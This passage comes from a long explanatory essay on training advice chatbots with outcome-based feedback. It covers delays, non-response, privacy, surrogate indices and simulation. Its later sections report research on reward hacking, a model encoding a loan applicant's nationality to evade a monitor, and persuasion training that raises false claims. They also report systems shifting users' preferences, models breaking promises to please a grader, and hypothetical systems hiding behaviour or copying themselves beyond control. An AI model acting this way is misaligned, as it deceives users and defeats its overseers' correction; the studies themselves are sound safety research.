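| The rater doesn't know | 70% | 0.155 |
| It succeeded | 80.8% | 0.33 |
| It failed | 59.2% | −0.02 |

The rater still prefers A in every case, because B would need a success rate above 97% to beat it. So the instruction can work even if raters follow it imperfectly. But it fails when the options are closer in value. If A were worth 0.25, A would still be the better advice, but raters would prefer B whenever B succeeded, which is 70% of the time.

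An instruction alone may also have little effect, since the participants in Aiyer and colleagues' study who thought outcomes shouldn't count were influenced by them anyway. The same paper cites research by Sezer and colleagues in which people relied less on outcomes after the researchers drew attention to the decision maker's intentions. Hiding the outcome from the raters who judge the advice would be more reliable. Developers could give these raters the odds instead, calculated from the recorded outcomes of similar cases.

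"Knowable" has to mean knowable to the chatbot, because a false claim about 8K looks reasonable to a shopper who can't check it. When neither the chatbot nor the rater knows the odds, as with a new drug or an untested course, they can learn them only from the results of earlier advice.

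## What does it cost to wait for real outcomes?

To learn from realized outcomes, a developer has to wait until people have acted on a model's advice and then find out how it went. If the advice was bad, some of them will already have been harmed.

### Delay

Developers update models faster than users can find out whether most advice worked. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor releases a new version of its coding assistant as often as every five hours. At that rate, it could release 67 versions in two weeks, before someone who had asked a chatbot for an exercise routine could tell whether it was working.

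Studies with a follow-up take even longer. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues asked people about a chatbot's advice two to three weeks after they received it. Participants talked to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o in July 2025, and the results appeared that November, when the version was 18 months old.

Old outcomes are still useful if they concern the advice rather than the model that gave it. If most beginners who took a certain statistics course dropped out, that is a reason for any chatbot not to recommend it to beginners. But a new model may give kinds of advice that the old one never gave, and the old outcomes don't cover those. Jackson and colleagues prefer to train each version on its own interactions, partly because they think training on an older version's data makes it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

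### People who never report back

Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their 2,302 participants for the follow-up, but they paid them £18 an hour, compared with at least £12 for the first session. Ordinary users aren't paid to come back. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) started with about 20,000 real conversations, but around 6,000 ended after a single answer. Those users may have left because the answer solved their problem or because they gave up.

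Missing reports distort the results most when people's likelihood of reporting depends on how things turned out. Suppose that 60 of 100 people who took a chatbot's advice did well and 40 did badly. If 10% of those who did well and 30% of those who did badly report back, the developer receives 6 good reports and 12 bad ones. The advice appears to succeed a third of the time instead of 60%, and collecting reports from more users won't change that. The developer could still compare two versions of the chatbot as long as the reporting rate for each outcome was the same for both versions.

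A chatbot's answers can also affect which outcomes people see. In the human study by Liang and colleagues, only buyers learned the result, so a non-buyer's second rating was still a judgment of the conversation. The hindsight-trained assistant was the better one, but it produced fewer outcomes to learn from. By the estimate given earlier, about 46 of 100 people left without buying after talking to it, compared with about 22 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback.

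Looking only at buyers would have overstated the difference between the two assistants. By the same estimate, average utility among buyers was about −0.2 with one assistant and 0.8 with the other, a gap of 1.0, compared with 0.59 when everyone was included. Liang and colleagues could include the non-buyers because they had defined the utility of leaving as 0. A real shop doesn't know whether a customer who left avoided a bad television or missed a good one.

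If a developer trained only on buyers' outcomes, an overly cautious chatbot could score very well. For example, a chatbot that wrongly told shoppers that no television had 8K resolution would send them away. None of them would discover the mistake by using a product, so it would not lower the chatbot's score.

Nobody observes the results of options people didn't take, but a developer can estimate them by varying the advice at random. Suppose a random half of a group of similar students hear about course A first, and the other half hear about course B first. Each student experiences at most one course, but the developer can compare the average results of the two halves to see which recommendation works better. Random assignment is easiest to defend when the developer has no good reason to think either course is worse.

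### Outcomes with many causes

A user who feels better three weeks after taking a chatbot's advice might have felt better anyway. To isolate the effect of the advice, Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions. In eight, participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The model's instructions about safety, concreteness and the use of personal information varied across these eight conditions. In the ninth, participants talked to it about their hobbies.

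About 76% of those who had discussed a problem later reported following the advice. They rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't followed it. Among people who had discussed their hobbies, those who followed the suggestions gave ratings that were higher by almost exactly the same amount. At the follow-up, the two groups' well-being did not differ measurably. A company that surveyed only its own users would probably take the higher ratings as proof that the advice worked.

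In each condition, roughly 6–8% of participants got worse on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety, enough to cross the threshold for a possible disorder. The rates were much the same among people who had only talked about their hobbies. Without that comparison group, a critic could also have mistakenly blamed the advice for the worse scores.

The trial still leaves some causes unclear. Luettgau and colleagues could not randomly assign people to follow the advice, and they relied on participants' own reports of having followed it. People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Every participant had a conversation, so the trial compares two kinds of conversation rather than advice with nothing. General well-being is also an imprecise measure of whether advice was good, since someone might get a pay raise with the chatbot's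 help and be no happier three weeks later.

Some effects may appear only after many conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which long exposure to sycophantic advice affected how satisfied people were with their social lives. A single-session trial would miss this effect.

With some decisions, researchers can observe real behavior without a long wait. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026), participants talked to an AI adviser, another person or nobody, then decided on a donation with real incentives. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ among the three groups. Training on those judgments would have favored the AI advisers' style, even though that style had no visible effect on donations.

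### Privacy

A developer who learns from outcomes has to link an answer to what later happened in the user's life. Luettgau and colleagues asked consenting participants about depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, work and social life, and kept all the data in their own secured storage. A company that collected the same information from millions of users would hold an intimate record of them, and also of the partners, relatives and colleagues they discussed, who had not consented.

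The effort and loss of privacy involved in learning real outcomes vary a great deal by subject. A shop already knows which televisions customers returned. To see whether a suggested edit survives, Cursor has to track changes to its users' code, which may be commercially sensitive but seldom concerns their health. For advice about a marriage, the developer usually has to ask the user what happened. Asking only volunteers respects people's privacy, but the results may not apply to people who prefer not to answer.

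### Harm from bad advice

One reason for simulating outcomes is the ethical objection to exposing people to bad advice. Whether that objection applies depends on where the advice comes from. People who use a chatbot already act on what it tells them, so declining to ask what happened next would not protect them. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, more than 60% of participants reported following the advice even when the stakes were high.

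Giving people something worse in order to measure the result is harder to justify, though online companies have done it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which pooled the knowledge of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, describes an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. Users worked harder to complete the same tasks and gradually came back less often. An experiment that deliberately gave people poor advice about medication could injure someone rather than just waste their time.

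Luettgau and colleagues reduced the danger by checking every message before participants saw it. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counselors rated the harmfulness of thousands of examples of advice, and the team trained a small language model on those ratings. During the trial, this model blocked any message it classified as harmful, and GPT-4o wrote a replacement. A later review found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, but without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. At that rate, about 9,600 people in a million would see potentially harmful advice in a single 20-minute conversation.

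The filter relied on experts to judge advice before anyone acted on it, so a study of realized outcomes needed anticipated-outcome feedback to be safe. The experts' agreement with one another was only slight to fair, and the team discarded examples on which they differed too much. Because of the filter, the trial also can't show what happens to people who follow harmful advice.

Evaluators can often judge advice without waiting for its real outcomes. An expert who knows the rules on tax allowances, for example, can mark an answer wrong before a user is fined. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes a test in which the British consumer organization put 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its researchers assessed the answers and found inaccurate and risky advice.

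### When an early measure misleads

If the final outcome takes too long, a developer can look at something that happens sooner. Software is a clear example of how far that earlier measure can diverge from the final outcome. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 programmers to estimate what changed after they adopted AI coding tools. It compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption may have been using AI privately.

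The table gives their estimates for programmers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
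| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Anyone who assumed that releases would grow in step with commits would have overestimated the gain in releases sixfold. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months did not rise in any.

The researchers attribute the narrowing mainly to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. The study is observational, although they checked its results in several ways, including against an earlier field experiment with autocomplete. It measures quality only indirectly, so a release made with AI could be better or worse than one made without it. The figures describe the effects of using the tools, not of training them. But a company that rewarded a coding assistant for producing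 commits would be rewarding something only loosely connected to software that people use.

### The surrogate index

Medical researchers may use an early measurement, such as tumor size, to predict a later outcome, such as survival. They call the early measurement a surrogate outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine several surrogate outcomes into one prediction, and what must be true for that prediction to be right.

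The method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment and records who received the new treatment and how they were doing soon afterwards. The other covers different people and records both their early measurements and their long-term outcomes, but not whether they were treated. The surrogate index comes from the second set:

I(s, x) = average of Y among people with S = s and X = x

Y is the long-term outcome, S is the early measurements, and X is what researchers knew about people beforehand, such as their age. The index is the expected long-term outcome for someone with those early measurements and that background. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated group's average with the untreated group's.

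Suppose that a company tests a new chatbot that advises students on online courses. It wants to know how useful students will find their course after a year, on a scale from 0 to 100, but has only the first month's results. Records of earlier students give the weight for each early measurement, and the experiment gives the chatbot's effect on it:

| Early measurement | Effect of the new chatbot | Weight from earlier students | Predicted effect after a year |
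|---|---|---|---|
| Share who finish the first month's work | +0.10 | 30 | 3 points |
| Rating after a month (1 to 5) | +0.2 | 5 | 1 point |
| Total | | | 4 points |

The prediction depends on three assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must mean the same thing for the students in the experiment as for the earlier students. Finally, among students with the same early measurements and background, the chatbot they used must make no further difference to the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption surrogacy.

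Surrogacy fails if the chatbot affects the outcome in a way that the early measurements don't capture. For example, the new chatbot might recommend easier courses. Students would then finish more of the work and give better ratings, but they would learn less, which would lower the usefulness of the course by 6 points. The true effect would be 4 − 6 = −2, so the company would adopt a worse chatbot. It couldn't detect the mistake from its data, because neither dataset records both the chatbot a student used and the result a year later.

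Predicting long-term outcomes from early results can still work well. Athey and colleagues tried it on a California job-training program that researchers had tested by experiment in four places. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and predicted them from Riverside's early results and records from the other three places. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare gave estimates close to the program's actual effect on employment over nine years. The margin of error was also 35% smaller, which would otherwise require a sample about 2.4 times as large.

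Researchers could check the prediction only because the nine-year results already existed. One proposal is to build a library of early measurements that have correctly predicted long-term effects in several studies. No such library exists for chatbot advice.

### What online platforms have learned

Recommendation services have the most experience with this problem, though they usually try to predict whether people will keep using the service, which is only indirect evidence of satisfaction. Sigerson and colleagues describe a typical task, which is to use a week of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users six months later. They note that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a model. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, most of which last between three days and three months.

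A simple prediction often does well. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of early data on a metric to predict its later value in 200 experiments at Netflix. Conclusions based on these predictions agreed with those based on the effects measured on day 63 about 95% of the time. However, the predictions missed at least a fifth of the changes that turned out to be clearly beneficial. Agreement could still be high because most of the changes had no clear benefit.

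The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that effects often change in size over time but seldom in direction. They named a few exceptions, including changes to the quality of what people see, which are directly relevant to advice. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks but then recovered, and after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

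Clickbait oversells an article, much as a false claim of 8K resolution oversells a television. Reversals are rare in general, but they cluster in cases like these, where something attracts people at first and disappoints them later. Hindsight feedback is meant to solve this same problem, so the general rarity of reversals is little comfort to a developer of advice chatbots.

Sigerson and colleagues also warn that a prediction rule from one kind of experiment can mislead in another, and that rules go out of date. Companies tend to stop an experiment early if its effect is very large, so they have few long-term results for their worst ideas. They conclude that a platform needs at least some long experiments to validate an early measure. But even one or a few can show how well the measure predicts.

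### Training on consequences that arrive quickly

In some products, real outcomes arrive soon enough to train on directly. Cursor's users, for example, usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. The company collects billions of tokens (words and parts of words) from these interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for any decline. If the tests go well, it releases the new version.

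Jackson and colleagues report these results from experiments in which different users received different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The assistant's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest, and the company gives no margins of error and does not explain how long an edit has to stay. But the users were real, which Jackson and colleagues stress as an advantage. They find it much easier to simulate the computer that runs the code than the person directing the work, and live training avoids the errors that a simulated user would introduce.

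The signal is also noisy, so each update needs a lot of data. The model learned to exploit the signal as well. Feedback will become rarer as assistants take on jobs that last hours, but Jackson and colleagues expect it to become more informative, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

A kept edit is still an early measure. It shows the user did not remove the code, which is better evidence than a compliment, but the code may contain a fault nobody has noticed. It may also belong to a program that never reaches a user, as the gap between commits and releases suggests.

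Kleine Buening and colleagues train on what users write next. If someone asks for a one-word answer and gets a sentence, they may complain, and the complaint shows what was wrong. The method gives the model its original conversation together with the user's next message, and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its answer. The signal for token i is:

A(i) = ln[P(token i, given the conversation and the next message) / P(token i, given the conversation)]

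Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens in the answer. If the complaint lowers the probability of a token from 0.5 to 0.1, the signal is ln(0.2), or about −1.6, and training makes the token less likely. If the message raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the signal is about +0.7. The method doesn't require human ratings or a reward model.

Four small models were trained on the 14,000 conversations that contained a follow-up. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved on all five benchmark scores. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more, rising from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on a set of hard math and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The answers in the conversations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so feedback on an older model's answers can still improve a newer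 model.

Only some of these messages, such as a report that the program crashed, describe a consequence of acting on the answer. Others, such as a request for a shorter version, show only that the user read it. Someone who took a job on the chatbot's advice is unlikely to return to the same conversation a year later and say how it went. The method therefore provides the most information about answers that people can try out or judge immediately.

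### The price of simulation

Simulated outcomes avoid most of these problems. In the shopping experiments, nobody had to wait for a delivery, every simulated visit ended in a known result, and no real customer bought the wrong television. Liang and colleagues mainly needed computing time. They used four Nvidia L40 graphics processors to run Llama-3.1-70B, which simulated the shopper, and took more than two days to generate one complete preference dataset. Training the assistant took another one or two days on a single processor.

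If all four processors ran for the full two days, they used 192 processor-hours, or about one minute for each of the 11,000 preference pairs. At an illustrative rent of $1 per processor-hour, the dataset would cost around $200. Collecting each pair in one session with a person, at the human study's rate of $1.10 per session, would cost $12,100, about 60 times as much.

Simulated hindsight accounted for only part of the computation, since the immediate feedback came from the same large model. The simulated outcomes added some text to generate and read. A developer who already uses a language model as the rater could therefore add simulated hindsight with fairly little extra computation. A longer simulation, such as one of a student's progress through a course, would need more.

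The bigger problem with simulation is that it may be wrong. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a study of medical advice, led by Andrew Bean, in which models that did well on standard tests did much worse when real people used them. Users often didn't know what information to provide, and they struggled to tell good advice from bad when an answer contained both. A simulated patient who described every symptom clearly and always picked out the good advice would hide both problems. Using a simulator therefore still requires some trials with real people.

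### When each kind of feedback is worth its cost

The choice depends on how soon the outcome arrives, how much harm a mistake does and whether anything available earlier predicts the outcome well.

| Feedback | Worth its cost when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating by the user | The user can see everything that matters | The tone of a letter |
| Expert or factual check | The facts are on record, or a mistake could do serious harm | The dose of a medicine |
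| Simulated outcome | The facts are on record, but the result also depends on what the user decides | Which television to buy |
| Real outcome within hours | Users can easily undo a mistake, and the product can observe the result | An edit to a program |
| Real outcome after months or years | Early measures may point the wrong way, and many later users would benefit | Which course to take |

A developer can combine several kinds of feedback. Expert checks can remove dangerous answers, and immediate ratings or simulations can supply most of the training data. The developer can then follow a small random sample of users for longer to test whether the earlier signals predict what happens. If 1,000 randomly chosen users all reply, the developer can estimate the share of all users who were satisfied to within about 3 percentage points. An estimate based on a million replies from people who chose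 to write in could be much further off.

Whether a long follow-up is worth the money depends on how often it would change a decision. Suppose 100,000 students will use a course adviser over the next year, and early measures favor version A over version B. Choosing the worse version would cost the average student $20. Following 2,000 students until the better version became clear would cost $40,000.

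| Chance that the early measures are wrong | Expected saving if results come at once | Expected saving if results take nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $50,000 |

If the early measures have a 1% chance of being wrong, the company should trust them. If the chance is 10%, the follow-up is worth its cost even when it takes nine months and only a quarter of the students are left to benefit. If it took the whole year, the results would come too late for all of these students, and the follow-up would be worth its cost only if it helped with later versions, for instance by showing how far to trust the early measures next time.

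## Does training on outcomes create new ways to game the signal?

A false claim that a television has 8K resolution stops working once the buyer has switched it on. But a system trained on outcomes can earn a high score in other ways without doing its job well. It can interfere with how people measure the outcome or change the evaluator's preferences. Some researchers see real outcomes as a way past the limits of human judgment, while others want human judgment to limit what a system can learn from outcomes.

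### The case for rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), argue that AI systems should learn mainly from what happens when they act. They object that "human prejudgement" limits performance. If an expert approves only plans that look promising, training discards any better plan whose merits the expert doesn't see. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded rewards", which come from measured effects. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from the student's exam results.

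People can also supply grounded rewards by giving feedback on realized outcomes. For example, a user who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty. Silver and Sutton expect such reports to produce better recipes than an expert's opinion of the recipe would.

A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so one proposed system has two levels. On the lower level, the assistant maximizes a reward built from measurements, such as a mix of heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter. On the upper level, the user's reported satisfaction adjusts the mix. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

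Silver and Sutton also expect this feedback to make the system safer. If an AI system told to make paperclips began to use up the Earth's resources, people's concern would change its reward before it went too far. They accept that this correction is not guaranteed. They also accept that systems that pursue goals for months would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret.

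### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that future systems will learn mostly from experience. But he argues that the proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved because it does not explain how to make such a system pursue what its designers intend.

One of Byrnes's objections is that a capable enough system could raise any of these measurements in ways that nobody wants. A fitness assistant that maximized its user's steps by any available means might force the user to exercise. Adjusting the mix of measurements doesn't help if every mix leads to dangerous behavior. A system could also influence users' satisfaction reports.

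He also argues that a system may end up with goals that differ from its reward. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would feel very rewarding. Some people with a drinking problem take a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant. These choices are sensible for people, but the parallel should worry developers because it suggests that a system could resist its own reward or act to change it.

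Developers now deal with such problems by watching for bad behavior and editing the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while and then fail, because a system that plans well enough will foresee the correction and hide the behavior. Lowering the reward afterwards also can't undo some actions, such as a system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control.

Byrnes is not much reassured by the friendliness of chatbots, because he thinks they get most of their behavior from imitating human text. A system shaped almost entirely by rewards would lack that influence. His argument therefore applies less directly to a chatbot that receives some outcome training on top of imitation. He is also nearly certain that the systems Silver and Sutton describe would only pretend to be kind, but his reasoning and analogies can't establish so strong a conclusion. He has no solution,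 though he thinks one probably exists.

The disagreement is largely about whether people can correct the reward in time. Silver and Sutton rely on people to notice a problem, object, and change the reward. That is plausible for a shopping assistant that recommends bad televisions, but much less so for a system that can conceal what it is doing or prevent the change.

### Approving one step at a time

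Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed nearly the opposite of training on outcomes. In their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a human or model overseer scores each step by forecasting whether it will help with the rest of the task.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the system's choice at step i to raise the total reward from then on:

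r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + …

As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. MONA raises only the score for the current step:

r_now(i) + r_approval(i)

The first term is the reward for the step itself. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the step helps with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step led to. A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, but it has an incentive to learn only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

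The method is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, where no single step would earn the high score alone. Suppose that an assistant first writes a checklist for a job and then does the job, and that the overseer marks the finished job against the checklist:

| First step | Score for the checklist | Score for the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough checklist | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
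| Undemanding checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the undemanding checklist, because that checklist makes the job easy to pass. MONA compares only 0.8 with 0.6 and favors the thorough one. This works even if the overseer never discovers the trick, as long as the undemanding checklist does not look better in advance.

### What happened in the MONA experiments

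Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial settings, using the same scores for both. Two of them used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model that is now well out of date.

In one experiment, the model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the programs were better.

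In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality indirectly without alerting the monitor, and scored higher than it could have without that information. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and its score was unaffected by the change.

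The third setting was a simple grid in which a program had to push a block into a hole in view of a camera. The further ahead the program planned, the more likely it was to interfere with the camera and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the overseer's forecasts. When the errors were large, the program had to plan several steps ahead to complete the task, but it could still complete it without gaming the reward.

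Another loan experiment is the most relevant to hindsight because it replaced the overseer's forecast with an observed result. A fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the success of that decision became the score for the rewritten application. Training still optimized only one step ahead, yet the model again learned to convey the applicant's nationality. An overseer who only read the text would have had no reason to prefer the version with the hidden information, but the outcome score rewarded it because it helped the copy make a successful decision.

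These settings were built to make gaming possible, and the language tasks had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues told the programming model to write incorrect solutions because it was otherwise too good for training to improve it much. The experiments show that outcome training can teach a model to deceive a monitor, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models trained on four purpose-built games with different kinds of loophole often learned to exploit the loophole without being told to.

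### From forecasts to observed outcomes

An overseer can let actual results influence the score to a greater or lesser degree. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of scoring a step, starting with the one they consider safest:

| How the overseer scores the step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Forecasts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects good plans that the overseer could not carry out |
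| Forecasts how useful the step will be if the system continues | Rejects good plans whose point the overseer cannot see |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high score without mentioning that it would come from gaming |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and looks at the result | The system may nudge the overseer into completing a trick unknowingly |
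| Lets the system finish the task in a simulation | The system can exploit any weakness that the simulation reproduces |
| Lets the system finish the task in reality | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They think the second will often be the right choice. RLHS is closest to the fourth, with a simulated shopper in place of the overseer. It has a similar weakness, because the chatbot can steer the shopper toward purchases that the simulator overrates.

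Farquhar and colleagues expect scores to rise and safety to fall further down the list. A search for good results can find plans that nobody understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer scoring that move in advance would have marked it down, which is the limit on performance that Silver and Sutton complain about. But the rules of Go define winning precisely, so a win counts as success even if nobody understands the moves behind it. When the measure is imperfect, a surprisingly high score may come from a brilliant plan or from gaming the measure, and an overseer who doesn't understand the plan can't tell which.

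MONA avoids plans that game the reward, but it also gives up brilliant ones. Farquhar and colleagues thought this trade-off was not worthwhile for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually catch and correct their reward hacking. They intended MONA for much more capable systems, and left it to others to compare the six kinds of score in realistic settings. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting and suspects that the most capable systems will need long-term goals. Silver and Sutton welcome that prospect, but Byrnes regrets it.

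### When the outcome is someone else's

Silver and Sutton include profit, sales and likes among the signals a system could learn from. A sale is a realized outcome for the seller, but the buyer has not used the product yet and is guessing how good it is. Training on sales can therefore reward misleading claims for the same reason that immediate ratings do.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Another language model, playing 20 people, chose between two versions of each message, and training made the model more likely to produce the version that most of them chose. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate language model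 then checked the messages for false claims and other harms.

The paper's abstract combines gains and harms from different training runs. The table takes both from the same run, using the variant with comments:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
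| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior. Across both models, harms rose in nine of ten cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception is the last row of the table, so winning an audience does not always require more falsehood. In sales, the models made only three or four more misleading pitches per thousand. That is a much smaller increase than Liang and colleagues found after training on immediate ratings, perhaps because El and Zou's models had a product description to work from and no customer requirement to satisfy.

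People partly shared the simulated customers' preferences. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, participants said they were more likely to buy after reading the trained Llama's description. None of them bought or used the product, so the study did not measure what a customer would have gained or lost.

A shop could make the signal better reflect buyers' interests by subtracting returns from sales. Suppose an honest chatbot advising 100 shoppers sells 40 suitable televisions, while a misleading one sells 70, of which 35 are unsuitable. If buyers return seven of those 35, the misleading chatbot still has 63 sales to the honest one's 40. The honest chatbot scores higher only if buyers return more than 30 of the 35. Many disappointed buyers keep what they bought because returning it is a nuisance, so the signal would have to give each return much more weight than a sale.

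### When the system changes the judge

Even if the outcome belongs to the right person, what that person wants may have changed by the time they judge it. RLHS assumes that the user's wants stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when wants can change and an AI system can influence them.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and would score each showing at −100. Once he has seen one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who scores each further showing at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

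| Whose judgment counts | One showing | Three showings |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is when each showing begins | −100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +300 |

Feedback collected a month later corresponds to the last row. The natural argument for it is that people judge best in hindsight, after they have had time to refine their views. But this feedback rewards the system for converting Bob after only one showing, because his original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues write that scoring this way gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people.

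Using Bob's original judgment would prevent this. But if Bob already believed the theories when the system was set up, the system would keep him believing them, and persuade him again if he began to doubt. More generally, people could never outgrow the wants they started with.

A fixed rule about when to collect feedback doesn't solve the problem either. Waiting longer gives the system more opportunities to influence someone and more time to benefit from that influence. But waiting also exposes some bad influence, such as clickbait. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait as one reason YouTube explored longer-term training.

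In a comparison of eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts, each rule either permitted objectionable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The strictest rule allows only behavior that every version of the person would prefer to having no system at all, which in Bob's case means the system can only leave him alone.

Mathematics can't determine which changes are acceptable. The numbers in the table would also fit a reluctant pupil whose teacher gets her to love the piano, and most people would be glad the teacher persisted. To tell the two cases apart, we have to judge the kind of influence involved.

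The studies by Williams and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues make the risk more concrete, but neither shows a deployed chatbot changing what people want because doing so had raised its ratings. Kanwal and Tran's proposed limit on preference shifts addresses this risk directly.

A developer can at least detect such changes by recording what people want before they receive advice. Bob's record would show his conversion, but the developer still wouldn't know whose judgment to trust.

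### Models that learn to please their grader

A system can also learn to aim directly for a favorable judgment. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such a model behaves like a well-intentioned one, so the researchers had to create situations in which the two would behave differently.

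Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though it needed that tool to complete its programming task.

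| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version could be very honest, but its honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences about programming style. The grader's influence grew during training. The results of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

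The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, but there are theoretical reasons to expect the pattern elsewhere. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a small simulation that training can spread a trait it never rewards if the trait tends to accompany actions that score well. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because a habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task, unlike a trick that works for only one kind.

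Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause. They mean outcomes that a computer can check at once, such as a program passing its tests, and they did not vary when the grader judged. Their results therefore do not directly address feedback given after a user has lived with the consequences.

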